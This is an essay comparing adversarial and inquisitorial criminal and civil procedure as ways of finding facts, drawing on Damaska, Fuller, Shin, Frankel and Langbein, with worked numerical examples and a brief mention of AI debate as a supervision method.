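# Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedure as Evidence about Fallible Fact-Finders

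## How the two procedures establish facts, and how their accuracy can be measured

A criminal court has to decide what happened in an event that none of its members saw. In an adversarial procedure, the norm in the United States, England and other common-law countries, the parties gather and present the evidence, and the fact-finder (the judge, panel or jury that decides what happened) mostly listens. In an inquisitorial procedure, the tradition of continental Europe and of many countries that modelled their courts on it, a judge or other neutral official directs the inquiry and questions the witnesses. Lawyers have argued since at least the nineteenth century over which procedure makes the fact-finder more likely to be right. Accuracy here means how often findings match what happened, which is separate from how fair the procedure seems to the people who go through it.

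Defenders of adversarial procedure hold that two rival advocates who each want to win will search harder for evidence, and expose each other's errors better, than a neutral official would. Defenders of inquisitorial procedure hold that a judge who investigates without taking a side will get the whole story, while advocates hide what hurts them and slant the rest. Others, mostly economists, think that neither procedure is better in general, and that which one works better depends on whether only one party holds the relevant information or the other side has some clue to it. Researchers who study how to supervise AI systems have recently become interested too, because in one proposed method, AI debate, two AI systems argue for rival answers and a human or weaker AI judge picks one.

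### One death on the road, tried twice

In the 1975 article *Presentation of Evidence and Factfinding Precision*, the comparative lawyer Damaska considers a driver who kills someone and stands trial for manslaughter by reckless driving. The court has to settle some external facts: how fast the car was going, the state of the road, what the traffic signals showed, and who was driving. It also has to settle internal facts about what the driver knew and intended, which it can only infer from the external ones. Finally, it must decide whether he fell short of the legal standard of care, and by how much. Damaska sets this last question aside because a legal evaluation can be sound or unsound, but not true or false in the way a statement about speed can. Claims about accuracy therefore concern only the external and internal facts.

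Germany uses an inquisitorial procedure. Under its *Criminal Procedure Code*, as it stood in early 2024, the prosecutor investigates with the help of the police and must look for exonerating as well as incriminating circumstances. Judges do little at this stage, and when the prosecutor applies for a judicial measure, the judge checks only whether the law permits it. (France still has an investigating judge who runs the inquiry in a small share of cases and does not then sit at the trial.) The results are recorded in a case file, or dossier, which the trial judge typically reads before the hearing. Damaska explains that nobody can question a witness usefully without some idea of the case. However, reading the file may also leave the judge with a theory of the case.

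In an inquisitorial trial, the presiding judge examines the defendant, who may refuse to answer, and then takes the evidence. Suppose a pedestrian saw the car enter the junction. She is the court's witness rather than either side's, and a lawyer who coached her beforehand would come close to committing an offence. She first tells what she saw in her own words, and the judge interrupts only to help her along, clear up a point or bring her back to the subject. The judge then asks her questions, some of which test her credibility. The other members of the court, the prosecutor, the defendant and defence counsel can ask questions afterwards, but by then she has given most of her information.

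The German court must take evidence on its own initiative on every fact that matters to the decision. If the speed is in doubt and nobody has asked for an analysis of the skid marks, the court has to order one. The parties may also apply for evidence, and the court can refuse only on listed grounds, for instance that the fact is already proved or the evidence is unobtainable. After the closing speeches, the defendant has the last word. The judges must then decide on the basis of the hearing. They can use the file to guide their questions but are not supposed to rely on it for the answers, so as a rule the pedestrian's earlier statement to the police cannot replace her testimony.

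In Germany, a single judge usually hears minor cases. For cases above that level, the typical court has one professional judge and two lay judges, who have almost the same rights as the professional during the hearing (Machura 2016, *The German Mixed Tribunal*).

In a common-law court, the police and prosecutor build the case for conviction over the same crash. The defence lawyer looks for other witnesses and perhaps hires a crash expert, and neither side is eager to hand over what it has found. The pedestrian becomes a prosecution witness, and may well go through her story in the prosecutor's office before she tells it in court. There she answers the prosecutor's short, precise questions. The defence then cross-examines her, asking how far away she was and whether she had looked up before she heard the brakes. Defence witnesses go through the same process with the lawyers' roles reversed.

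In an adversarial trial, the fact-finder has read nothing about the case. A judge may ask a question that plainly needs an answer, but a judge who does this too often risks reversal on appeal, and one without a file hardly knows what to ask. Jurors mostly have to keep quiet until they deliberate, when it is often too late to clear anything up. Some matters never reach them, because the two sides can agree to leave a fact out, the defence can decide not to raise an issue, and the rules of evidence exclude much relevant material that a continental court would hear. The jury finds the defendant guilty or not guilty without giving reasons, whereas continental judges must generally give separate reasons for their findings of fact and their conclusions of law.

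Damaska guessed that the inquisitorial court ends up with somewhat more information, but that this information might be less reliable. He offered no measurements of either the amount or the reliability.

### Two ideal types

Both accounts are simplified, and real courts of both kinds depart from them. The popular picture of the inquisitor as investigator, prosecutor and judge in one fits an older procedure that, according to Pawlik's *The Criminal Judge as Modern Inquisitor*, dominated German criminal justice until the beginning of the nineteenth century. A modern German trial has a prosecutor and usually a defence lawyer, and it ends with two opposing speeches. German law also allows cross-examination. If the prosecution and defence both ask for it, the presiding judge must leave the questioning of their witnesses to them and ask his own questions afterwards. Damaska reported in 1975 that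 nobody used this provision. He also reported that the parties in Scandinavia and Spain did examine witnesses, though not in the Anglo-American manner.

The labels are also untidy because of their history. According to Langer's *On the Origins of the Accusatorial/Inquisitorial Divide in Comparative Law*, the two terms once described kinds of process that coexisted within one legal system, and continental commentators began using them to compare countries in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries. Kessler, in *Toward an Account of the Nineteenth-Century Emergence of the Comparative Accusatorial/Inquisitorial Divide*, notes that scholars still disagree about how to define the terms and whether to keep them, and a chapter in *Power in International Criminal Justice* (2020) finds that they have limited descriptive value. The most workable definition is a narrow one based on the role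 of the judge. Sklansky (2009) recalls a 1991 opinion in which Justice Scalia, writing for a majority of the US Supreme Court, saw nothing magical in the two words and defined the difference this way.

### Who investigates, who presents, who decides

Even under the narrow definition, the two procedures differ in three ways that people often treat as one. The first is who looks for evidence before trial, either a state agency with a duty to investigate both sides or two parties who each investigate for themselves. The second is who calls and questions the witnesses in court. The third is who decides the case, lay people or professionals, and whether they sit apart or together.

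Adversarial and inquisitorial procedure can each be combined with almost any kind of fact-finder. Germany now has no juries, but it did under an act of 1877. Ronnau describes twelve jurors who sat apart from the judges and decided on guilt in serious cases, while three professional judges handled procedure and sentence. Jury trial therefore does not require Anglo-American advocacy. Adversarial procedure can also operate without a jury. Andoor (2020), in *Lay Participation in Criminal Proceedings in Germany and Wales*, describes how Wales has one adversarial tradition in which lay justices decide cases in the magistrates' courts and a judge and jury try them in the Crown Court. An American judge who sits without a jury hears the same partisan presentation that jurors would have heard.

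Damaska thought that who gathers the evidence, and whether the court or the parties decide which facts are in issue, have effects that in his words dwarf those of the way witnesses testify, even though the questioning of witnesses gets most of the attention. If he is right, an experiment that gives both procedures the same evidence and varies only who presents it leaves out most of the difference between them.

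The features of each procedure also depend on one another. A judge without a case file questions witnesses poorly, but Damaska argues that giving the judge a file weakens the adversarial contest, because the parties have less reason to put effort into a contest that may no longer decide the outcome. In the 1960s, a Croatian court tried having the parties question witnesses in place of the judge. The attempt was poorly prepared, and Damaska called the result a fiasco. Because the features interact, comparing whole countries reveals little about the effect of any single one. If German courts convict more often than English ones, the cause could be the prosecutor's duties, the judge's questions, the mixed panel, or a different selection of cases brought to trial.

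### Measuring accuracy when the truth is unknown

Even a clean comparison would face the problem of what to check the verdict against, which Damaska calls formidable. If a recording of the crash existed, the court would normally have seen it. Researchers who come later usually have the same evidence as the court, or less.

Accuracy also depends on two kinds of error, false convictions and false acquittals, and one can fall while the other rises. Suppose that 80 of 100 defendants are guilty. One procedure convicts 76 of the guilty and 6 of the innocent, which makes 4 false acquittals and 6 false convictions, or 10 errors in all. Another convicts 66 of the guilty and 1 of the innocent, which makes 14 false acquittals and 1 false conviction, or 15 errors. The second procedure is less accurate, but many people would still prefer it. Damaska insists on separating the question of how many errors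 a procedure makes, which is about truth-finding, from the question of how to divide them between the guilty and the innocent, which is about values. Conviction rates alone are not enough to answer either question.

The truth about real cases usually can't be known, so researchers use substitutes. The most direct is a simulated case with a known answer. Damaska sketched one in response to an experiment by Thibaut, Walker and Lind, whose test case had no right answer to score the verdicts against. Researchers would film a staged crash, list every fact that a viewer could observe, and show the film to people who then serve as witnesses. Half the judges would question the witnesses directly, perhaps with a short file, while the other half would listen as lawyers question witnesses they have prepared and cross-examine the rest. The researchers would also bias some judges in each group beforehand,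 for instance with clips that suggest what usually happens in such accidents. Each judge would then list their findings for the researchers to compare with the film.

A design like this can show which mode of questioning yields more correct findings, and whether bias does more damage under one than the other. It can't show much about investigation, because the experimenters supply the witnesses. The two procedures may also bring out different facts, and Damaska concedes that their accuracy can be compared only where those facts overlap. Suitable participants are hard to find, since few people in common-law countries can both examine witnesses and judge, and few on the continent are skilled cross-examiners. Nobody goes to prison after a mock trial, and participants convict more readily than real courts do. Damaska also admits that a list of precise facts suits the continental idea of truth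 better than the Anglo-American one, which stays closer to the whole untidy situation.

Studies of judge and jury agreement use real trials. While the jury is out, the presiding judge records the verdict that he or she would have given, and researchers count how often the two verdicts match. A defendant either did it or did not, so in every disagreement exactly one of them has the facts wrong. If they disagree in 20 cases out of 100, their errors add up to at least 20, and at least one of them has erred 10 times or more. These figures are minimums because they miss every case in which the same misleading witness fooled both. They also don't show who erred. Since judge and jury have sat through the same trial, the method provides evidence about the effect of who decides, but not about the other two differences between the procedures.

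Where a court assigns defence counsel randomly, by rota or by lot, each lawyer or type of lawyer gets a similar mix of clients, so a lasting gap in their results comes from the lawyers and not from the cases. By the same arithmetic, if one group's clients are convicted in 70 cases out of 100 and the other's in 60, and both groups of clients include the same number of guilty people, there are at least 10 errors between them. The comparison does not show whether the better lawyers freed innocent people or guilty ones. It measures how much an adversarial verdict depends on the advocate, but not whether an inquisitorial court would do better.

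Exonerations are the closest researchers get to knowing the truth in real cases. Sometimes new evidence, especially DNA, proves that a convicted person was innocent, and researchers can then review the trial to see what misled the court. This reveals almost nothing about false acquittals, which few people have reason to reopen. The sample is also skewed toward cases where the dispute is over identity, since DNA might show who was driving but not how fast, and toward murder and rape cases with long sentences, where volunteers and lawyers concentrate their effort. Counts are hard to compare across countries because a country that rarely reopens cases will have few exonerations however many innocent people it convicts.

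Staged reforms are natural experiments, real-world changes that can be studied much like an experiment. When a country replaces one procedure with another region by region, researchers can compare how outcomes change in the regions that have switched and in those that have not. If the timetable had nothing to do with local crime or local courts, the difference is the effect of the reform. This is the only one of the five methods in which researchers can observe a whole procedure being replaced under real conditions. But the data are limited to court and police statistics, such as convictions, time to judgment, people held before trial and reported crime. A fall in convictions may mean that fewer innocent people are in prison or that more guilty people are free. Reforms also tend to come with new prosecutors, new money and new ways to settle cases without trial, and researchers can seldom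 use the statistics to separate the effect of the adversarial hearing from the rest.

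## The case for partisan advocates

The best-known defences of adversarial procedure are theoretical. In them, a legal philosopher and a few economists describe ways two partisans could bring a fact-finder closer to the truth than one impartial official would.

### Settling too early

The psychological argument comes from Lon Fuller, a Harvard law professor, who made it most fully in a 1958 report on professional responsibility by a Joint Conference of the American Bar Association and the Association of American Law Schools. He imagined a judge deciding a dispute without advocates. The judge must work out the strongest case for one party, which takes real sympathy, and then do the same for the other. Afterwards he must become neutral again and distrust both cases. Fuller doubted that one person could play all these parts at once.

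He thought that in practice the judge settles on a familiar pattern early in the case. Suppose the file on a fatal crash describes a young driver, a Saturday night and long skid marks. The judge has seen many such cases. He needs a working theory, so forming one is not a sign of laziness or prejudice. But the theory soon turns into a conclusion. He remembers whatever fits it, and only half listens to the witness who saw the pedestrian step out from behind a parked van.

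When each side has an advocate, the defence lawyer makes sure that the van is properly considered. The judge doesn't have to build either case, so he can keep both readings open until he has heard everything. The 1958 report concluded that adversary presentation "seems the only effective means" of resisting the tendency to judge too soon. Markus, in *A Theory of Trial Advocacy*, adds that a tribunal with a preferred answer no longer tests it fairly, because it selects and interprets the data as an advocate would. Markus was an appeals judge in Ohio and chaired an institute that trains trial lawyers, so he was not a neutral observer.

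Fuller did not think partisan advocacy suited every question. *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication* (Fuller, 1978) describes a collector who left her paintings to two museums "in equal shares" without saying who should get what. Where each painting goes affects where all the others should go, so neither museum has a clear proposition to prove. Fuller also imagines a court that finds a railway negligent for not building an underpass at one crossing. If the same reasoning applied to every crossing on the line, the construction accidents might kill more people than the underpasses saved, and neither party has a reason to raise this. Two advocates are much better suited to arguing whether a driver ran a red light, because each can argue for a definite answer.

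Fuller's account of how judges think was an observation, which Thibaut, Walker and Lind later tested in the laboratory. He shows why one person should not do everything, but a system can divide the work without using partisans, as France does with its investigating judge. Fuller could answer that this judge will also settle on a theory early and pass on a file that reflects it. He would still need a further reason to think that partisans would investigate better.

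### Why two partisans might search harder

American lawyers have often claimed that partisans find more evidence. *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings* (Lind, Thibaut and Walker, 1973) quotes a legal scholar who held that investigation by a skilled advocate on each side gives the best chance of bringing out all the relevant facts. In *Advocates* (1999), the economists Dewatripont and Tirole offer an explanation. They assume that nobody can see how hard an investigator searches. An investigator who finds nothing may have searched for weeks or not at all, so a flat fee gives him little reason to search. They therefore consider rewards that depend on the decision, such as a lawyer's success fee.

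An example with invented numbers shows how this works. Anna and Ben crash into each other, and each sues the other. The court can make Anna pay, make Ben pay, or order no payment and leave both with their own repair bills. It orders no payment if it has no evidence against either driver, or equally good evidence against both. Looking for evidence against one driver takes a day and succeeds 40% of the time, regardless of the result of the search on the other. In 100 such cases, a full investigation would find evidence against Anna alone in 24, against Ben alone in 24, against both in 16 and against neither in 36. The court should therefore order a payment in 48 cases and no payment in 52.

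Suppose that a neutral investigator earns a fee only when the court orders somebody to pay, since otherwise he could collect it for doing nothing. He investigates Anna first and finds evidence against her in 40 of 100 cases. Stopping there guarantees his fee, while investigating Ben carries a 40 per cent chance of finding evidence that would cancel out the evidence against Anna and lose him the fee. He therefore investigates Ben only in the other 60 cases. In 16 of the 40 cases where he stopped, he would have found evidence against Ben as well, so the court wrongly makes Anna pay.

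Requiring him to commit to both searches in advance doesn't help much. The second search raises his chance of a fee only from 40 to 48 per cent, so the fee would have to be worth twelve and a half days' work to justify the extra day. If each search succeeded half the time, the second would add nothing to his chances, and no fee would justify it.

Each driver could instead have a lawyer who earns a fee only if the other driver has to pay. Anna's lawyer cannot win without evidence against Ben. If both lawyers search, Anna's lawyer wins 24 cases in 100, so a fee worth a little over four days' work is enough to make him search. The same is true of Ben's lawyer, so both search every time and the court makes none of the 16 mistakes. This takes 200 days of searching, compared with 160 for the neutral investigator.

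The result depends on rewards being tied to the outcome. If the court could pay the investigator for each piece of evidence, he would gain as much from the second find as from the first, and the case for two specialists would disappear. The example also doesn't cover a salaried official who searches thoroughly out of professional duty. Defenders of advocates reply that such an official has many other cases and must ration his time, while a lawyer owes his effort to the client. Markus similarly thinks that the drive to succeed is weaker in inquisitorial inquiry than in a contest between parties. How much professional duty makes up for this is an empirical question that the model can't settle.

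### What a judge can learn from silence

In *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (1998), Shin asks how well an arbitrator can use information that the parties already have, setting aside the question of effort. He compares an arbitrator who investigates alone with one who listens to two self-interested parties. He finds that the adversarial procedure is strictly better even when the investigating arbitrator is, on average, as well informed as the parties. This is surprising because the parties hide whatever hurts them, while the investigating arbitrator can use everything he finds.

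A simpler version, again with invented numbers, shows where the advantage comes from. In 100 disputes between a driver and the family of a pedestrian he hit, the driver was at fault in 50. The driver has proof of what happened in 90 per cent of cases, perhaps from a camera in the car, while the family has proof in only 30 per cent. Each side can withhold its proof but can't fake it, so each produces proof only when it helps their case. In the 50 cases where the driver was careful, he proves it in 45 and both sides are silent in 5. In the 50 cases where he was at fault, the family proves it in 15 and both sides are silent in 35.

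That leaves 40 cases in which neither party produces proof. An arbitrator who investigates alone and learns the truth in 60 per cent of cases, the average of 90 and 30, also has 40 cases left over, and has to guess in all of them. But when the parties produce nothing, the driver was probably at fault, because a driver who is not at fault almost always has proof.

| How the arbitrator decides | Wrong decisions in 100 cases |
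|---|---|
| Investigates alone and guesses in the 40 unresolved cases | 20 |
| Hears the parties and rules against the driver when both are silent | 5 |
| Hears the parties and tosses a coin when both are silent | 20 |
| Hears the parties and rules against the family when both are silent | 35 |

In this version, the adversarial procedure has an advantage only if the arbitrator interprets silence correctly. An arbitrator who ignores silence does no better than the lone investigator, and one who misinterprets it does much worse.

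Shin traces his result to increasing returns to a party's information, and the example shows a simple form of this. If the driver's access to proof rises from 10 to 30 per cent while the family's stays at 30, the arbitrator makes as many errors as before. Each further ten points removes five errors, because the driver's silence becomes stronger evidence. For an arbitrator who investigates alone, every ten points removes five errors from the start. So the parties' combined information is most useful when one of them knows far more than the other. If both had proof in 60 per cent of cases, their silence would be no evidence either way, and the two procedures would perform equally well in this version. Block and Parker later tested Shin's prediction in the laboratory.

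Shin's arbitrator has to be shrewd. Milgrom and Roberts, in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), considered a decision-maker who is not. If only one party has the information, a decision-maker can protect himself by assuming the worst about anything that party leaves vague, but a naive one won't think of this. Milgrom and Roberts showed that competition between informed parties can protect him instead. Suppose a car's recorder shows that it was travelling at 58 km/h, and both the prosecutor and the defence have the reading. If the judge is inclined to believe any lower speed, the prosecutor gains by producing the reading, and if he is inclined to believe any higher speed, the defence does. The judge therefore settles on 58 without having to suspect either side.

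This works only if the parties know the same facts and want opposite things. If neither side wants the court to hear a fact, such as that both drivers had been drinking, the naive judge never learns it. It also doesn't cover cases like the one with the camera, where usually only one side knows the fact. In those cases the outcome depends on the judge's skill.

### Where the assumptions may fail

The collision example gave Anna and Ben equally capable lawyers. If only Ben can afford one, nobody looks for evidence against him. The court makes Anna pay in 40 cases, 16 of them wrongly, and misses the 24 in which Ben alone should have paid. That makes 40 errors in 100 cases, compared with 16 for the neutral investigator who stopped too soon. According to a Louisiana State University page on American fact-finding, most criminal defendants are poor, and the state usually gives their lawyers too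 little money to hire experts and prepare properly. The exceptions are high-profile prosecutions such as the Oklahoma bombing case.

One answer is to let the judge help the weaker side. The encyclopedia article *Adversary System* connects this idea with the welfare state. Modern governments intervene when markets fail, and on this view a judge should intervene when competition between the parties fails. But a judge who intervenes often, and knows enough to do it well, starts to form a theory of the case, which is what Fuller wanted to prevent. Better defence lawyers would avoid this problem, but they cost money.

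In the economists' models, parties may hide evidence but cannot invent it. This fits a camera recording better than a witness whom a lawyer has prepared. Spaulding (2008), in *The Rule of Law in Action*, summarises and disputes the philosopher David Luban's argument that adversarial procedure permits and sometimes invites lawyers to obscure the truth. Luban also objects that it encourages them to press for more than their clients are entitled to. If lawyers can make a false account look as solid as a true one, the naive judge in the speed example hears two numbers and has no way to choose between them. Defenders rely on cross-examination to expose the false account, but a good cross-examiner can also make an honest witness look unreliable.

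Spaulding replies that lawyers seldom know enough to prejudge their own cases. Clients hold back information, opponents hold back more, and later events often overturn what a lawyer believed. A lawyer who argued a client's case less forcefully because he thought it false would often be wrong. This is close to Fuller's argument, applied to the lawyer instead of the judge. It is a good reason for lawyers not to judge their own clients, but it doesn't excuse hiding a document whose meaning is plain.

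Spaulding retells a story from the autobiography of the American contracts scholar Samuel Williston that shows how silence can mislead a court. Williston was defending a client in a financial dispute and had gone through the client's letters. The other side never asked about some of them, and nobody mentioned them at trial. The judge ruled for Williston's client, citing as one reason a supposed fact that Williston knew was false. Williston had the letter that disproved it in front of him and felt somewhat uncomfortable, but he said nothing. Spaulding thinks Williston described his duty of silence too categorically, but the episode is still a problem for Shin's argument, because the judge could not draw an inference from a missing letter he did not know existed. To interpret silence correctly, a fact-finder needs to know roughly how likely each side was to have evidence, and ordinary jurors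 have little experience to help them estimate this.

The law can also forbid the inference. In an American criminal trial, the jury may not hold the defendant's failure to testify against him, and the prosecution bears the burden of proof even when the defendant knows far more. If the driver in the example were on trial and nobody produced proof, the court would have to acquit him. Under this rule, courts would convict no innocent drivers but would acquit 35 of the 50 guilty ones. Many people would accept those acquittals to protect the innocent, but Shin's advantage in accuracy would be gone.

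### Rights instead of accuracy

Some defenders of partisan advocacy argue from rights rather than accuracy. The legal ethicist Monroe Freedman claimed in 1970 that partisan investigation brings out the most facts. Nearly thirty years later, his *Our Constitutionalized Adversary System* defended the system on the basis of individual dignity and rights, including the right to counsel, to confront witnesses and to make the government prove its case. On this view, even a guilty defendant is entitled to an advocate against the state, and evidence that another procedure convicts more accurately would not be decisive.

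Freedman illustrates the alternative with defence lawyers who served the state. In a Bulgarian treason trial, the lawyer told the court that the defence must help the prosecution find the objective truth, and ridiculed his own client's defence. The court convicted the man, the state executed him, and the authorities later found the verdict had been wrong. A lawyer in the trial of China's Gang of Four said he had no need to talk to his clients, because the police and prosecutors had already thrown away any untrue evidence. These examples count against trials without an independent defence, but they are weak evidence about modern Germany, where defence lawyers argue for their clients.

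Freedman also cites Jethro Lieberman, who thinks it a strength of the American system that most people it puts on trial are guilty. In Lieberman's view, fierce defence lawyers make the state reluctant to charge people it knows to be innocent. This is hard to check, because nobody can count the prosecutions that never happened. Freedman retells a more concrete example from John Mitchell. In one community, defence lawyers kept pointing out that drug charges rested on a single police officer's word. After four acquittals, the police began to use hidden transmitters and marked money to back up their evidence. This is only one local case, but it suggests that a partisan defence can improve the evidence in later cases as well as test the evidence in the current one.

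## The case for a neutral investigating judge

Marvin Frankel, a federal trial judge in New York, replied to Freedman's argument from rights in *Some Comments on Our Constitutionalized Adversary System by Monroe H. Freedman*. He complained that Freedman kept obscuring the problem Frankel had written about, how to find the factual truth in litigation. Critics like Frankel say that lawyers who want to win will hide or distort evidence as readily as they produce it, and some conclude that a judge should run the inquiry instead.

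### Lawyers who aim at victory

Jerome Frank, a federal appeals judge, criticized adversarial trials in his 1949 book *Courts on Trial*. Bankowski (1981), in *The value of truth*, calls the relevant chapter, "The Fight Theory vs the Truth Theory", a slashing attack. According to the fight theory, the truth comes out when each side struggles as hard as it can for its own interest. Frank granted that a partisan may find evidence that a disinterested inquirer would miss. But he argued that a lawyer tries to win, not to help the court discover the facts. The lawyer coaches his own witness to sound certain, and he rattles an honest but nervous witness on the other side until she sounds like a liar. Frank compared this to throwing pepper in a surgeon's eyes during an operation. He wanted to keep adversarial procedure but have the government take some responsibility for finding evidence.

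After nine years as a trial judge, Frankel (1975) took up many of Frank's positions in *The Search for Truth*. When two sides contradict each other about whether a driver ran a red light, one of them is wrong. So at any given time, a considerable share of the lawyers trying cases would lose if the whole truth came out. They have many lawful ways to prevent this. A lawyer can end his questions just before the embarrassing answer, or look for an expert who will support his side. Because the rules forbid him to use evidence he knows is false, he may prefer not to listen to his client's tape recordings. The court waits for whatever the parties bring and almost never knows what they have left out.

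Frankel agreed that the same techniques expose liars, but he thought they worked about as well against honest witnesses. He said that his factual claims rested on introspection, observation, reading and talks with other judges, and that he had not counted anything. A trial judge is well placed to notice lawyers' tricks, but he misses the ones that fool him, and he never sees the mistakes a neutral investigator would have made in the same cases.

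Frankel tried the obvious remedy of asking more questions as a judge, but mostly gave it up because an American judge watches the case from what he called a peak of "Olympian ignorance". A judge without a file may expose one side's secrets and never learn of the other's, or pursue an idea that better-informed lawyers have already checked and dropped. The jury will also look for hints in his questions. Frankel admitted that Charles Wyzanski, a trial judge he admired, had instead become more active over the years. Frankel also had little hope that better training would help, since much of what trial lawyers learn is how to limit and control the facts a witness gives.

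He therefore thought the system itself had to change. He asked American lawyers to consider whether a judge with an investigative file would do better, and whether courts should record testimony early, as some foreign systems do, before anyone can tamper with it. His own draft rule was more modest. Unless a privilege applied, a lawyer would have to tell the court and the other side about relevant evidence he did not intend to use, and question witnesses so as to bring out the whole truth. Under this rule, Williston would probably have had to reveal the letter that disproved the judge's supposed fact.

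Frankel conceded that the rule might be visionary or outrageous, or both. He asked why a client would pay for a lawyer with divided loyalties, and whether lawyers who had to judge their own cases would still fight hard for them. He would choose liberty over truth if he had to, but he doubted that the choice was so stark.

### Paying to mislead

The economist Gordon Tullock objected, most fully in *Trials on Trial* (1980), that adversarial procedure wastes money. If one party is in the right, the other's spending mostly pushes the court toward the wrong answer, and the first party has to spend more to offset it.

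In an invented example, two drivers dispute $9,000. The truth is easier to prove than a falsehood, so each dollar spent by the driver in the right counts double, and each driver's chance of winning equals his share of the total counted in this way. If both spend $2,000, the driver in the right wins two times in three, and neither driver would gain by spending more or less. Another $1,000, for example, would raise the chance of the driver in the right from 67 to 75 per cent, worth only $750 to him, and the other driver's from 33 to 43 per cent, worth about $860. If both spent $1,000, their chances would be the same as before. Half of the $4,000 therefore has no effect on their chances, and the court is still wrong in a third of such cases. If only the driver in the wrong cut his spending to $1,000, the court would be right in 80 per cent of them.

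Tullock thought that the same money would do more good if a judge spent it, since a judge has no reason to mislead himself. Whether he was right depends on what the parties' money buys. In the earlier example of Anna and Ben, each lawyer's search produced either real evidence or nothing, so both searches helped the court. In the contest above, money buys only persuasion. Real lawsuits involve some of each, and nobody can work out the proportions from the theory alone. Tullock's argument is also weaker when neither side is entirely right. If both drivers were careless, each one's spending may correct the other's exaggerations.

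### Two ways of questioning a witness

Witness psychology gives a more specific reason to distrust partisans. Damaska points out that every way of questioning a witness distorts testimony somewhat, each in its own way. The pedestrian who tells her story freely decides what to include, so she may mention something nobody thought to ask about, such as a van parked near the crossing. She may also wander off the subject or leave out something important. A lawyer's narrow questions get precise answers, but only on the points the lawyer has chosen.

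A leading question suggests its own answer, as in "You only looked up when you heard the brakes, didn't you?" It may add a detail to the testimony that was never in the witness's memory. Damaska reports that continental systems strictly prohibit judges from asking such questions.

He thinks preparing witnesses does very serious damage, even when the lawyer behaves ethically. Suppose the pedestrian clearly remembers the crash but not the traffic light. When she meets the prosecutor in his office, she senses that he expects the light to have been red, and she unconsciously fills the gap. By the trial, she seems to remember seeing a red light. Cross-examination may not help much, because she now sincerely believes what she says.

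Judge-led questioning has the weakness Fuller described. A judge who has formed a theory about speed from the file may never ask about the van. Letting the pedestrian speak first gives some protection, since she may mention the van anyway. Damaska also thinks a hostile questioner may be better at exposing faulty perception or memory.

He concluded that it would be "treacherous" to declare either method better at finding the truth on these grounds. Some of the psychology was based on intuition rather than experiment, though researchers have since tested how much partisan interviews distort testimony.

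### Langbein's German court

The best-known case for judicial inquiry is *The German Advantage in Civil Procedure*, a 1985 article by the legal historian John Langbein. It concerns civil disputes, such as a claim for damages after a crash, not the criminal trials described earlier. In a German civil case, each side's first written statement sets out the facts in detail, attaches or lists the main documents, and names possible witnesses. The judge studies these statements, discusses them with the parties, and decides which issues need evidence and in what order. If the first issue decides the case, nobody has to investigate the others.

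An American trial usually takes place in one continuous stretch, so each side must prepare beforehand for everything that might come up. A German court can hold another hearing if something unexpected emerges, so lawyers can prepare less. Langbein describes this as a system with no division between pretrial and trial.

The judge leads the questioning, as in a German criminal trial, and dictates a summary for the record. The lawyers suggest witnesses but normally don't interview them beforehand. Langbein thought that few practices could make testimony less reliable than the American one of having partisans prepare and then question witnesses.

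He was equally critical of partisan experts, whom American trial lawyers call saxophones because the lawyer plays the tune. The German court chooses and instructs the expert, who writes an opinion and answers the parties' comments on it. The parties can still challenge him, but he does not depend on either of them for his fee.

Langbein wanted to keep advocates and move only the gathering of facts from them to the judge. German lawyers propose lines of inquiry, criticise the evidence and argue the law for their clients. This partly answers Fuller, because each side still has someone to present its case forcefully. However, the judge has to begin sorting the issues before he has heard those arguments in full.

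### Replies to Langbein

In 1988, Ronald Allen and three co-authors published a reply to Langbein whose subtitle asked for "more details and fewer generalities" in comparative scholarship. They stressed how hard it is to compare the efficiency, accuracy or fairness of two whole systems, and disputed parts of his account of witnesses and experts. German lawyers and witnesses, for instance, may be less strictly separated in practice than he suggested. Samuel Gross had already argued in *The American Advantage* (1987) that inefficient litigation has value because its expense discourages people from going to court. Langbein answered Allen's group in *Trashing the German Advantage* (1988), saying he had meant to start a serious discussion of large questions in civil procedure.

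The German civil judge also investigates less than the phrase "judicial fact-gathering" implies. The court may call only witnesses the parties have named, so if neither party names the van driver, the judge will usually not find him. American discovery, the stage before trial when each side can demand documents and testimony from the other, gives parties much stronger means of uncovering what an opponent wants to hide. Judicial questioning may produce less distorted testimony from known witnesses, but it does not help the court find others.

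Murray's *A Comparative Law Experiment* describes a small mock trial in which students at Harvard Law School tried the same car accident case under American and German procedure. A passenger had sued the driver of the other car, and a neighbour said that this driver had gone past a stop sign. The neighbour was also angry with the driver for not paying for shrubs that the driver's car had damaged. In the American version, an investigator found this out before the trial and a lawyer questioned the neighbour about it. In the German version, nobody had interviewed the neighbour and neither the judges nor the lawyers asked about a grudge, so it never came up.

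This did not change the result, because the evidence about the stop sign did not convince the German-style judges anyway. They held the driver negligent because the road was straight and open, and she would have seen the other car if she had looked. Both courts found the passenger 20 per cent at fault and awarded him $10,000. The agreement means little because Murray presided over both trials, and the only other judge in the German version had been one of the three jurors in the American one, so he or she probably already knew the jury's award. The case also had no known right answer.

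The difference in effort is more informative. The American-style lawyers worked a total of 64.5 hours, and the German-style lawyers 19.2. Eleven of the American hours were Murray's estimate for preliminary steps that the students did not carry out, but the largest difference was in preparing for the trial or final hearing, which took 39.5 hours in the American version and 6.7 in the German one. He also calculated the parties' total costs, which were $6,258 in the American version and $1,352 in the German one, or about $1,840 with the time spent drafting pleadings included. Murray warned that one simple simulated case could not establish an advantage for either system. It does illustrate how judicial control could save work, and one way it could miss something.

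Comparisons of real courts give less support to a general claim for judge-led procedure. Spamann's *Legal Origin, Civil Procedure, and the Quality of Contract Enforcement* found no systematic difference between common-law and continental-style countries in the length, cost or complexity of first-instance cases. On a subjective measure of how enforceable contracts were, common-law countries scored above those in the French legal tradition but below those in the German and Scandinavian ones. German courts may therefore have some advantage that courts in other countries with judge-led procedure lack. These measures do not show how often courts get the facts right.

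The legal scholar Oscar Chase argued that American culture rules out German-style reforms. Langbein (1997), in *Cultural Chauvinism in Comparative Law*, replied that such cultural stereotypes protect an inefficient and unjust system from criticism. Even if Langbein is right about culture, Americans could not simply copy the German rules, because those rules depend on a particular kind of judge.

### Motivation, time and open-mindedness

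The investigating judge must first want to find the truth, even though he doesn't benefit personally from an extra day of searching. Langbein thought the German judicial career provides this motivation. Judges join young, their superiors assess them for promotion, and they must give written reasons that an appeal court can examine. These incentives are real, but they reward work that superiors can see. A promotion board can notice a badly reasoned judgment or a long backlog much more easily than a witness whom nobody called. If the board cares about backlogs, judges have a reason to close cases quickly.

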